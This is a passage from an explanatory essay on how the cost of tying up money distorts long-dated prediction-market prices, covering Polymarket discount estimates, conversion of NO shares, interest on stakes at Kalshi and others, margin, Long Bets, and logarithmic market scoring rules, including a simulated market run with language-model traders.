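| 60% | 57.6 cents | 40 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 90% | 86.4 cents | 10 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 99% | 95.0 cents | 1 cent | 4.0 cents |
| 100% | 96.0 cents | none | 4.0 cents |

At a 60% chance, a small error in the estimated odds matters more than the whole discount, but at 99% the discount accounts for four-fifths of the gap between the price and the full payout. Near-certain contracts also avoid a problem with the formula, which can't hold for both sides of an evenly balanced market.

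Doubt is smallest when the event is over but the platform hasn't yet paid. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the railway station in Kostyantynivka, a city in eastern Ukraine, by 31 August 2025. It settled as NO on the morning of 1 September, and in the hours before, NO holders could sell for 99.9 cents to buyers willing to wait for the full dollar. Gebele and Matthes found many such trades. The most successful buyer made $23,616 from 34,994 of them, with a median profit of four cents and a median wait of about an hour.

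These trades show that people will pay to avoid waiting even when the outcome is known, but not how much a long wait costs. Prices this close to $1 move in steps of a tenth of a cent, so even the smallest discount for an hour's wait is a return of several hundred percent a year.

### Estimating the discount from the highest prices

Contracts rarely stay open for months after the outcome is known. To study longer waits, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts that traders treated as nearly certain well before settlement. From 323,342 Polymarket markets listed up to the end of 2025, they kept those that ran for at least two weeks, had enough trading and price data, and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They then dropped markets that later reversed sharply, which left 36,349. About three-quarters of these belonged to multi-outcome events, where a special exchange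 reduces the discount, so the main estimates exclude those markets.

A contract at 90 cents can still carry plenty of doubt. Suppose two contracts both settle in six months, and one costs 98 cents while the other costs 93. The wait is the same, so the extra five cents probably reflect doubt. Gebele and Matthes therefore estimated D from the highest prices at each horizon, which they call the frontier. A frontier price P converts into a yearly return of

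P^(−365/days to settlement) − 1.

A contract priced at 98 cents with 180 days to go returns 4.2% a year if it is certain to pay $1. If it has a 0.5% chance of failing, the return for waiting alone is only 3.1% a year. Any doubt left about contracts on the frontier therefore makes the discount for waiting look larger than it is.

The highest price at a given horizon could be an old quote or a fluke, so Gebele and Matthes drew the frontier at three levels: the lowest yearly return on offer at each horizon, the return that only 0.1% of observations fell below, and the return that only 0.5% fell below. These averaged 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89% a year. The lowest is less than the roughly 4% that a US Treasury bill paid in 2025, so either some buyers accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere, or nobody could actually trade at some of the prices. The study uses the midpoint between the best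 bid and the best offer, which can be unreliable when few people are trading.

The yearly return also varied with the time left until settlement. It was high in the last days, levelled off about 20 days before settlement and rose again to a peak at around 230 to 260 days. The returns at the end are high partly because prices can only move in fixed steps. With a bid of 99.9 cents and an offer of $1, the midpoint is 99.95 cents, which implies a return of 20% a year when settlement is one day away.

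### How much of the error the discount explains

Gebele and Matthes then compared 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more, from 4,273 markets, with what each contract paid. The gap between payoff and price grew by 0.0168 cents for each additional day until settlement, or about six cents over a year. They divided each price by D, capped the result at $1, and measured this gradient again.

| Frontier used to estimate D | Average yearly return | Remaining gradient over a year | Reduction |
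|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 6.1 cents | – |
| Lowest return | 3.06% | 3.2 cents | 48% |
| 0.1 percentile | 4.36% | 2.4 cents | 60% |
| 0.5 percentile | 6.89% | 0.8 cents | 88% |

With the 0.5-percentile frontier, the remaining gradient is indistinguishable from zero. Gebele and Matthes call this frontier conservative, but it attributes more to waiting than the other two do. It also uses lower prices, so it is the most likely to include real doubt.

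A frontier drawn from a set of prices might correct those prices well but fail on others, so Gebele and Matthes divided the events into five groups and adjusted each group with a frontier drawn from the other four. The reductions were slightly larger, at 56%, 67% and 93%, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual events.

The adjustment improved overall accuracy much less. The next table covers 507,412 daily prices, including many below 90 cents. The calibration error is the average squared gap between prices and how often contracts paid out.

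| Time to settlement | Brier score before adjustment | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 0.032 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 30–60 days | 0.063 | 0.27% | 5.2% |
| 60–120 days | 0.085 | 0.34% | 12.0% |
| 120–180 days | 0.086 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| Over 180 days | 0.107 | 0.61% | 20.0% |

The Brier score improves by less than 1% at every horizon, but even a perfect correction can have a small effect on it. Suppose contracts trade at 94 cents and 96% of them pay out. Their average Brier score is 0.0388, and raising every price to 96 cents lowers it to 0.0384, an improvement of 1%. Nearly all of the score comes from the 4% of contracts that fail, and an adjustment for waiting can't identify which ones will fail.

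Even by the calibration measure, four-fifths of the error beyond 180 days remained. The discount explains part of the bias in long-dated prices, but little of their total error.

### Exchanging NO shares for cash before settlement

When an event has several possible outcomes and only one can win, traders can get some of their money out early through an arrangement Polymarket calls negative risk. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* gives the example of an election whose possible outcomes are Trump, Harris and Other. A NO share on Other pays $1 if Trump or Harris wins, so its holder can exchange it for one YES share on each of them.

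NO shares on different outcomes of the same event are together partly equivalent to cash. Suppose a trader holds one NO share on each of candidates A and B in a three-way race with C. A and B can't both win, so at least one of her shares will pay, and both will pay if C wins. Her two shares are therefore worth $1 plus a YES share on C. Polymarket will make that exchange, and she can spend the dollar immediately. In general, m NO shares on different outcomes convert into m − 1 dollars and a YES share on each of the other outcomes.

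This changes what NO shares should cost. Suppose an event has n outcomes and everybody knows which will win. The NO shares on the n − 1 losers convert into n − 2 dollars and a YES share on the winner. That YES share is worth D, because it pays $1 only at settlement. The average price of the NO shares should therefore be

[(n − 2) + D] / (n − 1) = 1 − (1 − D)/(n − 1).

With D = 0.96 and five candidates, four NO shares convert into $3 and a YES share worth 96 cents. The total is $3.96, or 99 cents per NO share. Each would cost 96 cents in separate markets. If each NO share cost only 98 cents, a trader could buy all four for $3.92 and gain four cents by converting them. Fees weaken this effect. For example, a 1% conversion fee would lower the 99 cents to about 98.

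YES on the certain winner still costs 96 cents, but YES on each of the four losers now costs one cent instead of four. Conversion therefore corrects most of the overpricing of longshots but does not reduce the discount on the favourite. It has no effect on a question with only two outcomes, since the formula gives D when n = 2. It also requires a complete list of outcomes. If new candidates might enter a race, Polymarket adds placeholders and an "Other" outcome, which covers fewer candidates as Polymarket names the newcomers.

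Gebele and Matthes compared the highest near-certain prices week by week. At most horizons, these prices were closer to $1 in convertible events than in separate markets. Among convertible events, they were closer to $1 in those with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. This order matches the formula, but differences in doubt could also contribute to it, because a field of eight usually includes more hopeless candidates than a field of three.

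Trading records show that people use the exchange. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimate that traders made $1.086 million from conversions, compared with $32,283 from buying complete baskets of YES or NO shares to hold until settlement. The conversion figure excludes a suspicious burst of trades that made $381,748 in seven minutes.

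Polymarket converts NO shares into YES shares but not the other way round. In order books sampled in April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes in which traders could have profited by buying NO shares and converting them, but 2,098 in which YES shares were too cheap relative to NO shares. In the simplest case, one YES share on every outcome costs less than $1 in total. One of those shares must win, so doubt about the winner can't explain the discount, but a buyer has to wait until settlement to collect.

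Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at 90 cents or more earned 1.29% in events with shared collateral and 0.59% elsewhere, although conversion should make many favourites more expensive and so reduce their returns. But these returns aren't adjusted for time, and convertible events probably run longer, so their yearly returns could still be lower. Markets in convertible events made up 30% of the Polymarket markets that Gebele and Matthes collected, but 67% of those that passed the first screen for duration, trading and price data.

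### The comparison with Kalshi

Gebele and Matthes also compared Polymarket's separate markets with contracts on Kalshi, which pays interest on open positions. Kalshi's highest prices were closer to $1 and fell less as the wait grew longer. Interest should have this effect because it makes waiting cheaper. The comparison is only suggestive, as they acknowledge, because the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees, questions and rules for settling contracts.

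Kalshi also has a feature that frees some of a trader's money when their bets can't all lose. In an example from Kalshi's *Collateral Return*, a trader buys NO on one candidate for Secretary of State at 60 cents and NO on another at 70 cents. At least one of the bets must pay $1, so a trader who has switched the feature on has only 30 cents tied up instead of $1.30. This feature, rather than interest, may be why some Kalshi prices are close to $1.

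Prices on different platforms can also differ by as much as the discount for waiting a year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched equivalent contracts across ten platforms and found average price differences of 2–4%. These differences can last because a trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another can't redeem the pair.

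A small discount on near-certain contracts doesn't mean Kalshi's other prices are accurate either, as Le's estimated slopes for political contracts between 5 and 95 cents show.

### Contracts that failed and doubt that grows with time

The study's most serious problem is that it dropped markets that looked nearly certain and then reversed. Gebele and Matthes wanted to remove contracts with real doubt, but traders couldn't have known in advance which contracts would reverse.

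Suppose there are 100 contracts on different events, each with a 4% chance of happening within a year. If traders demand no return for locking up their money, the correct price for NO is 96 cents. About four of the events happen, and NO pays nothing on those contracts. Dropping them from the sample leaves 96 contracts that cost 96 cents and paid $1, so traders seem to earn 4.2% a year for waiting even though the price included no compensation for it.

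The doubt in these contracts also shrinks as the deadline approaches, just as a discount for waiting does. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, NO is worth 98 cents with six months left and 99.7 cents with one month left. A discount of 4.2% a year produces the same prices. Only the contracts that fail could help distinguish doubt from a discount, and the study removed those that reversed sharply.

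Doubt about an outcome can depend heavily on the deadline. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied Polymarket questions listed with several deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, YES cost 20 cents for a strike by the end of February, 63 cents for one by the end of March, and 75 cents for one by the end of December. Those contracts were far from certain, but a nearly certain NO also becomes riskier with a later deadline.

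Prices also often fail to anticipate events. Fan and colleagues looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen and found that, one day before the first public report, prices were on the right side of 50 cents for only 56% of them. The sample leaves out events that never happened, so it doesn't show how often a NO contract at 95 cents loses.

The reductions of 48% to 88% could therefore be too high or too low. They are too high if doubt about the frontier contracts grows with the horizon, because some of what the study attributes to waiting is then doubt. But dropping the failures can also make them too low. Suppose that, over a year, waiting lowers a contract's price by three cents and correctly priced doubt lowers it by another three. The surviving contracts would be priced six cents below $1. A frontier free of doubt would account for three of those cents, so waiting would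 seem to explain half the gradient. If the failures were included, contracts would be underpriced by only three cents on average, and waiting would explain the whole gradient. Testing the frontier on other events doesn't solve either problem, because every event went through the same screen.

There is better evidence that some discount exists. Gebele and Matthes checked examples from the frontier by hand and found contracts on whether the Earth is flat, whether US inflation would reach 8.1% in 2025, and whether the United States would default on its debt by 2027. Prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default, imply a US default risk of roughly 0.15% a year, far below even the lowest average frontier return of 3.06%. These are selected examples, but doubt about the event is a poor explanation for their discounts.

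Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe included favourites that lost and still found that favourites were underpriced. In every price band from 50 to 99 cents, contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and at 95 cents or more the difference was between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. They didn't separate these results by time to resolution, so the cost of waiting is only one possible cause of the underpricing.

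Dropping the failures doesn't undermine the finding about total error. A contract that trades at 96 cents and fails has a Brier score of 0.92, and adjusting its price upwards makes the score slightly worse. If more such contracts had been included, the discount would have explained an even smaller share of the error.

### The risk of a wrong ruling or a failed platform

A trader who is certain about an event may still doubt that the contract will pay. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market settles. A first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. A disputed case takes four to six days. The voters can decide that neither side won, in which case every share pays 50 cents.

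The six-day delay costs less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar at 5% a year, but a wrong ruling could cost a trader the whole stake. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some UMA holders had bets in the markets they were ruling on.

Disputes are rare, however. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed Polymarket markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Even if every dispute ended in a wrong ruling, the average loss would be less than a cent per dollar of winning shares. The risk is greater for contracts with vague rules, and traders may overestimate it.

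If the risk of a wrong ruling is the same for every contract, it lowers all prices equally regardless of time to settlement, so it barely changes Gebele and Matthes's gradient. But it does inflate the yearly returns they report near settlement. A one-cent discount for this risk looks like a return of 13% a year when 30 days remain, but only 1% when a year remains.

The risk that the platform will be hacked, shut down or unable to pay is harder to separate from the cost of waiting, because it accumulates over time as interest does. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that the estimated discount combines the two. Someone who only wants to know how likely the event is doesn't need to separate them, because neither reflects doubt about the event. A platform trying to improve its prices has to know which is larger, because interest at the market rate compensates traders for waiting but not for the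 risk of losing everything. Buterin allowed 3% of his stake for the risk that Augur would fail, about five times the interest he would have paid to borrow that stake for two months.

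## Paying interest on stakes and other ways to free collateral

If money in a prediction contract earned as much as a bond, a trader who would otherwise buy the bond would lose nothing by waiting for the contract to resolve. Three platforms now pay something close to a bond's return. On 10 October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on customers' cash and open positions. Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a "Holding Reward" on selected markets. Interactive Brokers, a US stockbroker, pays interest on contracts listed by its own exchange, ForecastEx.

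| | Kalshi | Polymarket | Interactive Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published rate | 3.50% (December 2026) | 4.00% (May 2026) | 3.38% (November 2026) |
| What earns it | Cash and all positions | Positions in selected markets | Positions in ForecastEx contracts |
| Price used to value positions | Last trade of the day | Midpoint of bid and offer | Closing market value |

All three rates can change at any time. Kalshi paid 3.95% in January 2025 and, according to Maresca, 3.25% in early 2026. Interactive Brokers paid 3.83% in July 2025 and 3.13% a year later, and Legal Sports Report's *Interactive Brokers Prediction Markets Review* (2026) lists 3.38% for that November. Someone who buys a ten-year contract therefore has to guess what the platform will pay, whereas a ten-year bond's payments are known in advance. Kalshi also limits interest to eligible users in the United States with an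 average balance of at least $250. The 7% it advertises applies only to perpetual futures, which track the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire.

Kalshi and Polymarket fund these payments differently. In early 2025, Kalshi said it was passing on the interest a bank paid on the account holding its users' funds. Polymarket pays its reward from the company's own treasury and reserves the right to cap the total. Every extra dollar in an eligible market therefore costs Polymarket four cents a year, which may be why the list of eligible markets is short. In March 2026 it had 13 entries, all political. Nine were on the 2026 midterms or on events "before 2027", such as a ceasefire in Ukraine, and the other four were on the 2028 presidential election. The list did not include the contract on the return of Christ or any question with a wait of five or ten years.

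Traders can also collect Polymarket's reward without making a bet. Polymarket counts both YES and NO shares when it values a position, and anyone can split $1 into one of each. A person with no opinion about the 2028 election could hold equal numbers of both and earn about 4% a year. That money would count as participation in the market but add no information to the forecast.

### Interest on the stake and on its market value

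All three platforms pay interest on a position's current value, which can differ greatly from what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price then drops to 25 cents. She has put in $500 but earns interest on $250, which at Kalshi's current rate is $8.75 a year instead of $17.50. A Treasury bill would have kept paying interest on the full $500.

Interest on the original stakes would be hard to fund. Suppose one trader buys YES at 50 cents and another buys the matching NO at 50 cents, and the exchange holds the $1. The YES buyer later sells to a third person for 80 cents. The two current holders have paid $1.30 between them, but the exchange still has only $1 earning interest. The market values of YES and NO always add up to about $1, so interest on market value never costs much more than the collateral earns.

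Market value is also the right basis for deciding whether to keep a position. If the price falls to 25 cents, the trader could sell and put 25 cents in a bond, so 25 cents is all she gives up by holding on. The drawback is added risk, because her interest falls when the bet is going badly and rises when it is going well. This makes the bet slightly larger instead of providing a steady income.

If the price stays the same until settlement, interest on market value equals interest on the stake, and its effect on the no-trade range is simple. Let S be what $1 grows to at the platform's rate by settlement. A YES share bought at p then returns q on average plus p(S − 1) in interest, so the trader buys if

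q + p(S − 1) > pR, which is the same as q > p(1 + R − S).

The same holds for NO, with 1 − q in place of q and 1 − p in place of p. Interest narrows the no-trade range from R − 1 to R − S, and the range disappears if the platform pays as much as the trader could earn elsewhere. Interest also widens the range of possible prices. With an outside return of 5% a year, interest of 3.5% moves the limits for a ten-year contract from 38.6 and 61.4 cents to 17.9 and 82.1 cents.

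*Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post about Kalshi's announcement on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, considers a trader who knows that electric vehicles will have more than 20% of the market in 2030. A YES contract cost 89 cents and would pay $1, but 89 cents in five-year US bonds at 4% would grow to more than $1.08, so even this trader would do better with the bonds. If the contract also pays 4% interest and its price stays at 89 cents, the trader ends up with about $1.19.

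### Traders with better uses for their money

Kalshi pays close to the US Treasury bill rate, which is enough to compensate traders who would otherwise hold Treasury bills. The next table shows the width of the no-trade range on a five-year contract for traders who could earn more elsewhere.

| Outside return a year | Without interest | With 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 18.8 points | none |
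| 5% | 27.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 7% | 40.3 points | 21.5 points |
| 10% | 61.1 points | 42.3 points |

The long-run share returns in the bottom two rows overstate the problem for many shareholders. Part of the return on shares is compensation for risk, and many people also own bonds. Someone who owns both can move bond money into a contract and leave the shares alone, so the bond rate is the right comparison for her. Interest doesn't solve the problem for people who would otherwise put every spare dollar into shares.

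blackdiamand, in *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, is pessimistic about this. The author, an adviser to the play-money site PlayMoney, wrote in 2024 that Interactive Brokers paid half a percentage point less than the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, and that over ten years a trader would therefore need an edge of about 20% over traditional investments. Half a point a year adds up to only about 5% in ten years. The figure of 20% makes sense if the traditional investments pay nearly two points a year more than the platform does, which is plausible for shares but not for Treasury bills.

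Interest does even less to attract skilled bettors. On Kalshi, idle cash and every open position earn the same rate, so interest doesn't affect the choice between a two-year contract and a series of weekly ones. The trader in the earlier example, who could expect to multiply her free cash eightfold in two years of weekly bets, would still put only about 0.5% of her bankroll into the two-year contract. Polymarket's reward favours its selected long markets, but 4% a year is tiny compared with what she could expect from weekly bets.

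### Maresca's simulated markets

It is hard to test whether interest makes real prices more accurate. Contracts that have spent two full years under Kalshi's policy only began to settle in late 2026, and any change in their accuracy could come from easier or harder questions. Maresca therefore simulated markets, keeping the information the same and changing only the wait and the interest.

Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and each starting with $10,000. The instructions gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. The event's true probability, which the traders didn't know, was either 5% or 95%. Each trader saw the results of 200 private random draws with that probability, so one might learn that 12 of the 200 had come up YES. They then traded YES and NO contracts for ten rounds through an order book like Kalshi's.

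After the last round, each trader divided any remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one. In half the markets the event was four days away, and these investments earned next to nothing. In the other half it was two years away, and the safe asset paid 8% in total while the risky one returned 20% on average. Half the markets of each length also paid interest on contracts at the same rate as the safe asset. Maresca ran 400 sessions, 100 of each of the four kinds. The table shows the averages, all measured at the end of the last round except total trading.

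| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of price from true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

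The longer wait added 0.72 points to the pricing error without interest and 0.12 points with it, a reduction of 83%. Interest had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth that traders committed to two-year contracts from 17% to 62%, even though the risky asset was still available and paid more on average. It had less effect on the gap between bids and offers, which stayed about twice as wide as in the four-day markets.

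The 83% is a rough figure. The estimated benefit of interest was 0.60 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.1. When Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds instead of using the last one, the longer wait added 0.32 points, and the benefit of interest was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the wait in the last round was 0.40 points and could have been chance when the price was measured as the midpoint between bid and offer, which is how Polymarket displays prices.

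More surprisingly, the wait had little effect to begin with, although the extended version of Antweiler's model predicted an effect of six points. Page and Clemen had found gaps of 4.7 to 10.9 points on Intrade at prices of 20 and 80 cents, more than 100 days before settlement. Maresca suggests that earlier work overstated the problem because distant events are also more uncertain, a difference that the simulation removes.

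This is a good reason to doubt that the whole Intrade gap came from waiting. It doesn't explain why the simulated traders departed so far from the theory, which also holds information constant. This may be partly because they weren't strict about profit. With a safe asset that pays 8%, two people who both mean to hold to the end should trade only if their beliefs differ by at least eight points. But with 200 draws each, the highest and lowest beliefs among ten traders would typically be only about five points apart. Strict profit-seekers would have ended up with almost no contracts, but these traders had 17% of their wealth in contracts. They may have hoped to resell and found no buyer, or simply accepted bets that paid less than the safe asset. They kept trading at prices where people should stop according to the theory, and this would have kept prices accurate.

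The language models trading in this study don't seem to have counted the full cost of waiting. Maresca argues that language models tend to be more rational than people in economic experiments, which should make that cost matter more, and this may be true in general. The study also left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, the ones a long wait is most likely to deter, because in trial runs they put most or all of their money into the outside investments.

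The design also left out some of the conditions that make interest on market value risky. All trading took place before the two years began, and the interest depended on the price in the last round. No news arrived during the wait, so no trader saw a $500 position fall to $250 and earn less interest as a result. There was only one market, so no trader had to choose between a two-year contract and a good bet for next week. The true probability was always 5% or 95%, so the results provide little evidence about questions with probabilities near 50%.

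The simulation is most convincing on participation, where the effect is far larger than its margin of error and fits the arithmetic of the no-trade range. Real traders would probably respond in the same direction, as the higher prices of near-certain contracts on Kalshi also suggest. More money in a market could help even if the average price hardly changes, because research cited by Maresca shows that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

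### Investing the collateral in shares

Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio instead of just paying a bond rate. Each trader's returns would reflect their attitude to risk. Someone who would otherwise own shares could then bet without giving up the return on shares.

The new risk is that shares can fall. If the collateral behind a $1 contract is in shares and they drop 30%, the exchange has only 70 cents to pay a dollar. It could ask traders for more money, hold extra collateral from the start, or stop promising a dollar. In the third case, each complete set would hold one unit of an index fund, and the winning side would receive that unit, whatever it was worth by then. A trader who would otherwise have invested in the same fund would have R = 1 measured in fund units, so her no-trade range would disappear.

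The price could then be wrong for another reason, if the event affects share prices. Suppose a recession has a 20% chance, and a fund unit will be worth $80 if there is one and $120 if there isn't. The expected value of a unit is $112. A YES share pays one unit if there is a recession, so it has a 20% chance of paying $80. Its expected value is $16, or 14.3% of the expected value of a unit. Someone who cares only about expected profit would pay no more than that, and the price would understate the chance of a recession by almost six percentage points.

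A Kelly bettor who already keeps all her money in the fund would instead pay up to 20% of a unit, because the fund's growth multiplies her whole bankroll whether she wins or loses and so doesn't affect her calculation. The size of the error depends on how cautious traders are, as in Manski's and Gjerstad's models. The error doesn't arise for an event with no effect on shares. In either case, investing the collateral leaves bankrolls as limited as before and doesn't help a trader who has better bets to make.

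A version of this now exists for institutions that own bitcoin. Shubnell (2026), in *Anchorage, Kalshi Prime let institutions use custodied bitcoin as margin*, reports that clients of Anchorage Digital, a cryptocurrency bank, can pledge bitcoin and stablecoins (digital dollars) as collateral for trading on Kalshi Prime. The assets stay at the bank, and the client keeps any gain in bitcoin's price. Buterin had to arrange something similar himself when he borrowed against his ether. But if bitcoin's price drops sharply, a trader can lose the position even though nothing about the event has changed.

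### Margin and loans

Margin would let traders open positions with less than the full stake. In March 2026, a Kalshi affiliate got a licence to act as a futures broker. But Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) noted that the CFTC would still have to approve changes to Kalshi's rulebooks before anyone could trade event contracts without full collateral. Kalshi applied in September, and as of early December the CFTC doesn't appear to have ruled. Kalshi already offers margin on perpetual futures, in an account separate from customers' prediction balances.

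Hoffman describes the September request as involving margin loans to customers, while Tupikova describes it as involving large traders posting less than full collateral. The difference matters for long waits. If a broker lends a trader the missing money and the exchange still holds the whole dollar, that dollar is still tied up, and the trader pays interest on the loan. This helps her if she can earn more on her cash elsewhere than the loan costs, but it doesn't remove the ordinary cost of waiting.

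If traders deposit only part of their stakes, as in a futures market, most of their money stays free. When each side deposits a fraction m of its stake, the width of the no-trade range falls from R − 1 to m(R − 1). For a two-year contract and an outside return of 5% a year, the range is 10.3 points wide with full stakes and about two points wide with 20% deposits. Margin of 20% also lets traders back five times as many contracts with the same money, which loosens the limit set by their bankrolls.

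An event contract can become worthless before anyone has collected more money from the loser. If the loser can't pay, the broker, the clearing house or the winner bears the loss.

A trader who buys on margin can also lose money on a long-dated bet even if her prediction is correct. If she buys YES at 50 cents with a ten-cent deposit and the price falls to 40 cents in the first year, her deposit is gone, and she must add money or the broker will close the position. If she had paid the full 50 cents, she could have waited for the event. A longer contract gives the price more time to fall this far, so margin suits a patient trader only if she keeps a lot of cash in reserve, which partly ties up that cash too.

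Manifold, the play-money site, has at times lent traders back part of their stakes while a question was still open. A trader can use the loan to bet on questions that settle sooner. But if she loses both bets, she owes more than she has. A play-money site can write off the debt because it creates the currency, though this causes some inflation. A real-money exchange would need a lender willing to take the loss.

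Loans would help NO holders most on contracts about unlikely events, where each NO share ties up the most money. But blackdiamand warns that paper losses hurt when the size of a loan depends on the current value of the position. Suppose YES costs two cents and the lender advances 90% of the value of a NO share, or 88.2 cents. The trader puts in the other 9.8 cents herself. If a burst of enthusiasm raises YES to ten cents, NO is worth 90 cents, and the lender will advance only 81. She has to repay 7.2 cents or sell, and selling leaves her with 1.8 cents of her original 9.8.

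blackdiamand's own plan for PlayMoney avoided stakes on long questions altogether. Forecasters would earn reputation points, and the site would give more weight to those with more points and more play money. No capital is locked up, but the plan assumes that people who are good at near-term forecasts are also good at distant ones.

### Long Bets

On Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, a person pays $50 to publish a prediction, and a challenger can then bet against it. Both stake the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years. The foundation invests the stakes in a cautious fund and keeps half of the growth. When the bet ends, both stakes and the other half of the growth go to a charity that the winner chose.

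Writing in 2017, the essayist Gwern worked out how sure of winning a bettor would have to be for the bet to raise more for charity than investing the same money in shares. If shares return 7% a year and the stakes grow at 3%, the bettor's chance of winning after t years must be at least

½ × (1.07/1.03)^t.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed if stakes grow at 3% | If stakes don't grow |
|---|---|---|
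| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 15 years | 89% | impossible |
| 18 years | 99% | impossible |

Gwern thought 3% was optimistic, given the foundation's share of the growth. Even at that rate, a ten-year bet makes financial sense for both sides only if each is at least 73% sure of winning. The interest therefore removes less than half of the cost of waiting. The rule that both sides must stake the same amount is another obstacle. A person who thinks an event is 20% likely has no reason to bet on it at even odds against someone who thinks it is 1% likely, although their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

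The site's most famous bettor, the investor Warren Buffett, kept his money elsewhere. In 2008, he bet that an index fund of large US companies would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. According to Gwern, the stakes, $640,000 in all, went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Two parties who trust each other can choose their own investment and so avoid most of the cost of waiting. An exchange that matches thousands of strangers would have to choose one investment for all of them or keep track of many.

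Giving the winnings to charity keeps the bets legal in the United States, and it may attract people who would have donated the money anyway. They still lose something by betting, because the charity could have used the money years earlier. The rule also prevents bankrolls from growing. A good forecaster who wins ten bets has no more money to stake on the eleventh than on the first, so money never moves towards better forecasters as it does in a market of Kelly bettors.

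By February 2017, after almost 15 years, Long Bets had registered only 29 bets. Twenty were still running, and excluding Buffett's, they held $41,800 in total. Gwern offered to bet against many of the published predictions and found few or no takers. He blamed the site's failure on the even odds, the poor return on stakes, and a lack of upkeep and publicity. People who enter such bets to make a public argument may not mind the poor return, but their stakes are then weak evidence of how likely they think the event is.

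## Budget limits and delayed rewards under scoring rules

Order books, like Long Bets, often have nobody willing to take the other side of a bet on an obscure question. In *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, Fortnow and Sami (2012) compared two Intrade contracts on 30 January 2012. The best bid and offer put Barack Obama's chance of re-election between 53.3% and 53.9%. For Sarah Palin endorsing Mitt Romney, they were 15.1% and 99.0%, a range so wide that it gave almost no information about the probability.

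The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule, an automated market maker that lets a sponsor take the other side of every trade at a limited cost. It works with any number of people, unlike the two older methods that Hanson (2003) started from in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. Betting markets break down when few people trade. A scoring rule works with a single forecaster, but when the crowd is large it leaves the sponsor with many separate forecasts to combine.

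### Paying each trader for improving the forecast

The sponsor posts a starting forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. If her forecast scores lower, she pays the difference. She can't change the old forecast's score, so under a proper scoring rule she maximizes her expected payoff by reporting her true belief.

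The payments largely cancel out because each trader's new forecast is the next trader's old one. The sponsor owes only the last forecast's score minus the first's, however many people take part. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group therefore costs the sponsor no more than an individual.

The logarithmic version multiplies the logarithmic score by a liquidity parameter, L. A trader who moves the forecast from p to r receives

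L ln(r/p) if the event happens, and L ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't.

The same rule can run as a shop that sells shares. If traders have bought y YES shares and n NO shares from the program, it quotes a YES price of

e^(y/L) / (e^(y/L) + e^(n/L)).

Take a market with L = 100 and a price of 0.50. A trader believes the event is 90% likely and wants to move the price to 0.90, but if the event then failed to happen she would owe 100 ln(0.50/0.10) = $161. She can afford to lose only $20. That takes her to the price r at which 100 ln[0.50/(1 − r)] = 20, so

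r = 1 − 0.50 × e^(−0.2) = 0.59.

She has paid $20 for 36.7 YES shares, about 55 cents each, and she gains $16.66 if the event happens. Another trader with the same belief and budget would move the price from 0.59 to 0.665. Eight such traders, including her, would bring it to just under 0.90.

The sponsor loses the most if traders push the price of the correct answer from 0.50 to 1. With L = 100, that loss is L ln(1/0.50), or about $69, and the sponsor has to set this money aside until settlement. Doubling L would double both the reserve and the money traders need to move the price by the same amount.

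### What waiting does to the price

These figures leave out the outside return, R. Page and Clemen's traders buy YES only if q > pR, so a trader here stops buying YES once the price reaches q/R. If the price is above 1 − (1 − q)/R, she buys NO until it falls to that level. She doesn't trade when the price is between those two values.

The next table shows the same market with L = 100 when all traders believe the probability is 90% and money earns 5% a year elsewhere.

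| Wait | Price at which they stop | Total they put at risk | Number of $20 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 cents | $161 | 8.0 |
| 1 year | 85.7 cents | $125 | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 81.6 cents | $100 | 5.0 |
| 5 years | 70.5 cents | $53 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 55.3 cents | $11 | 0.6 |

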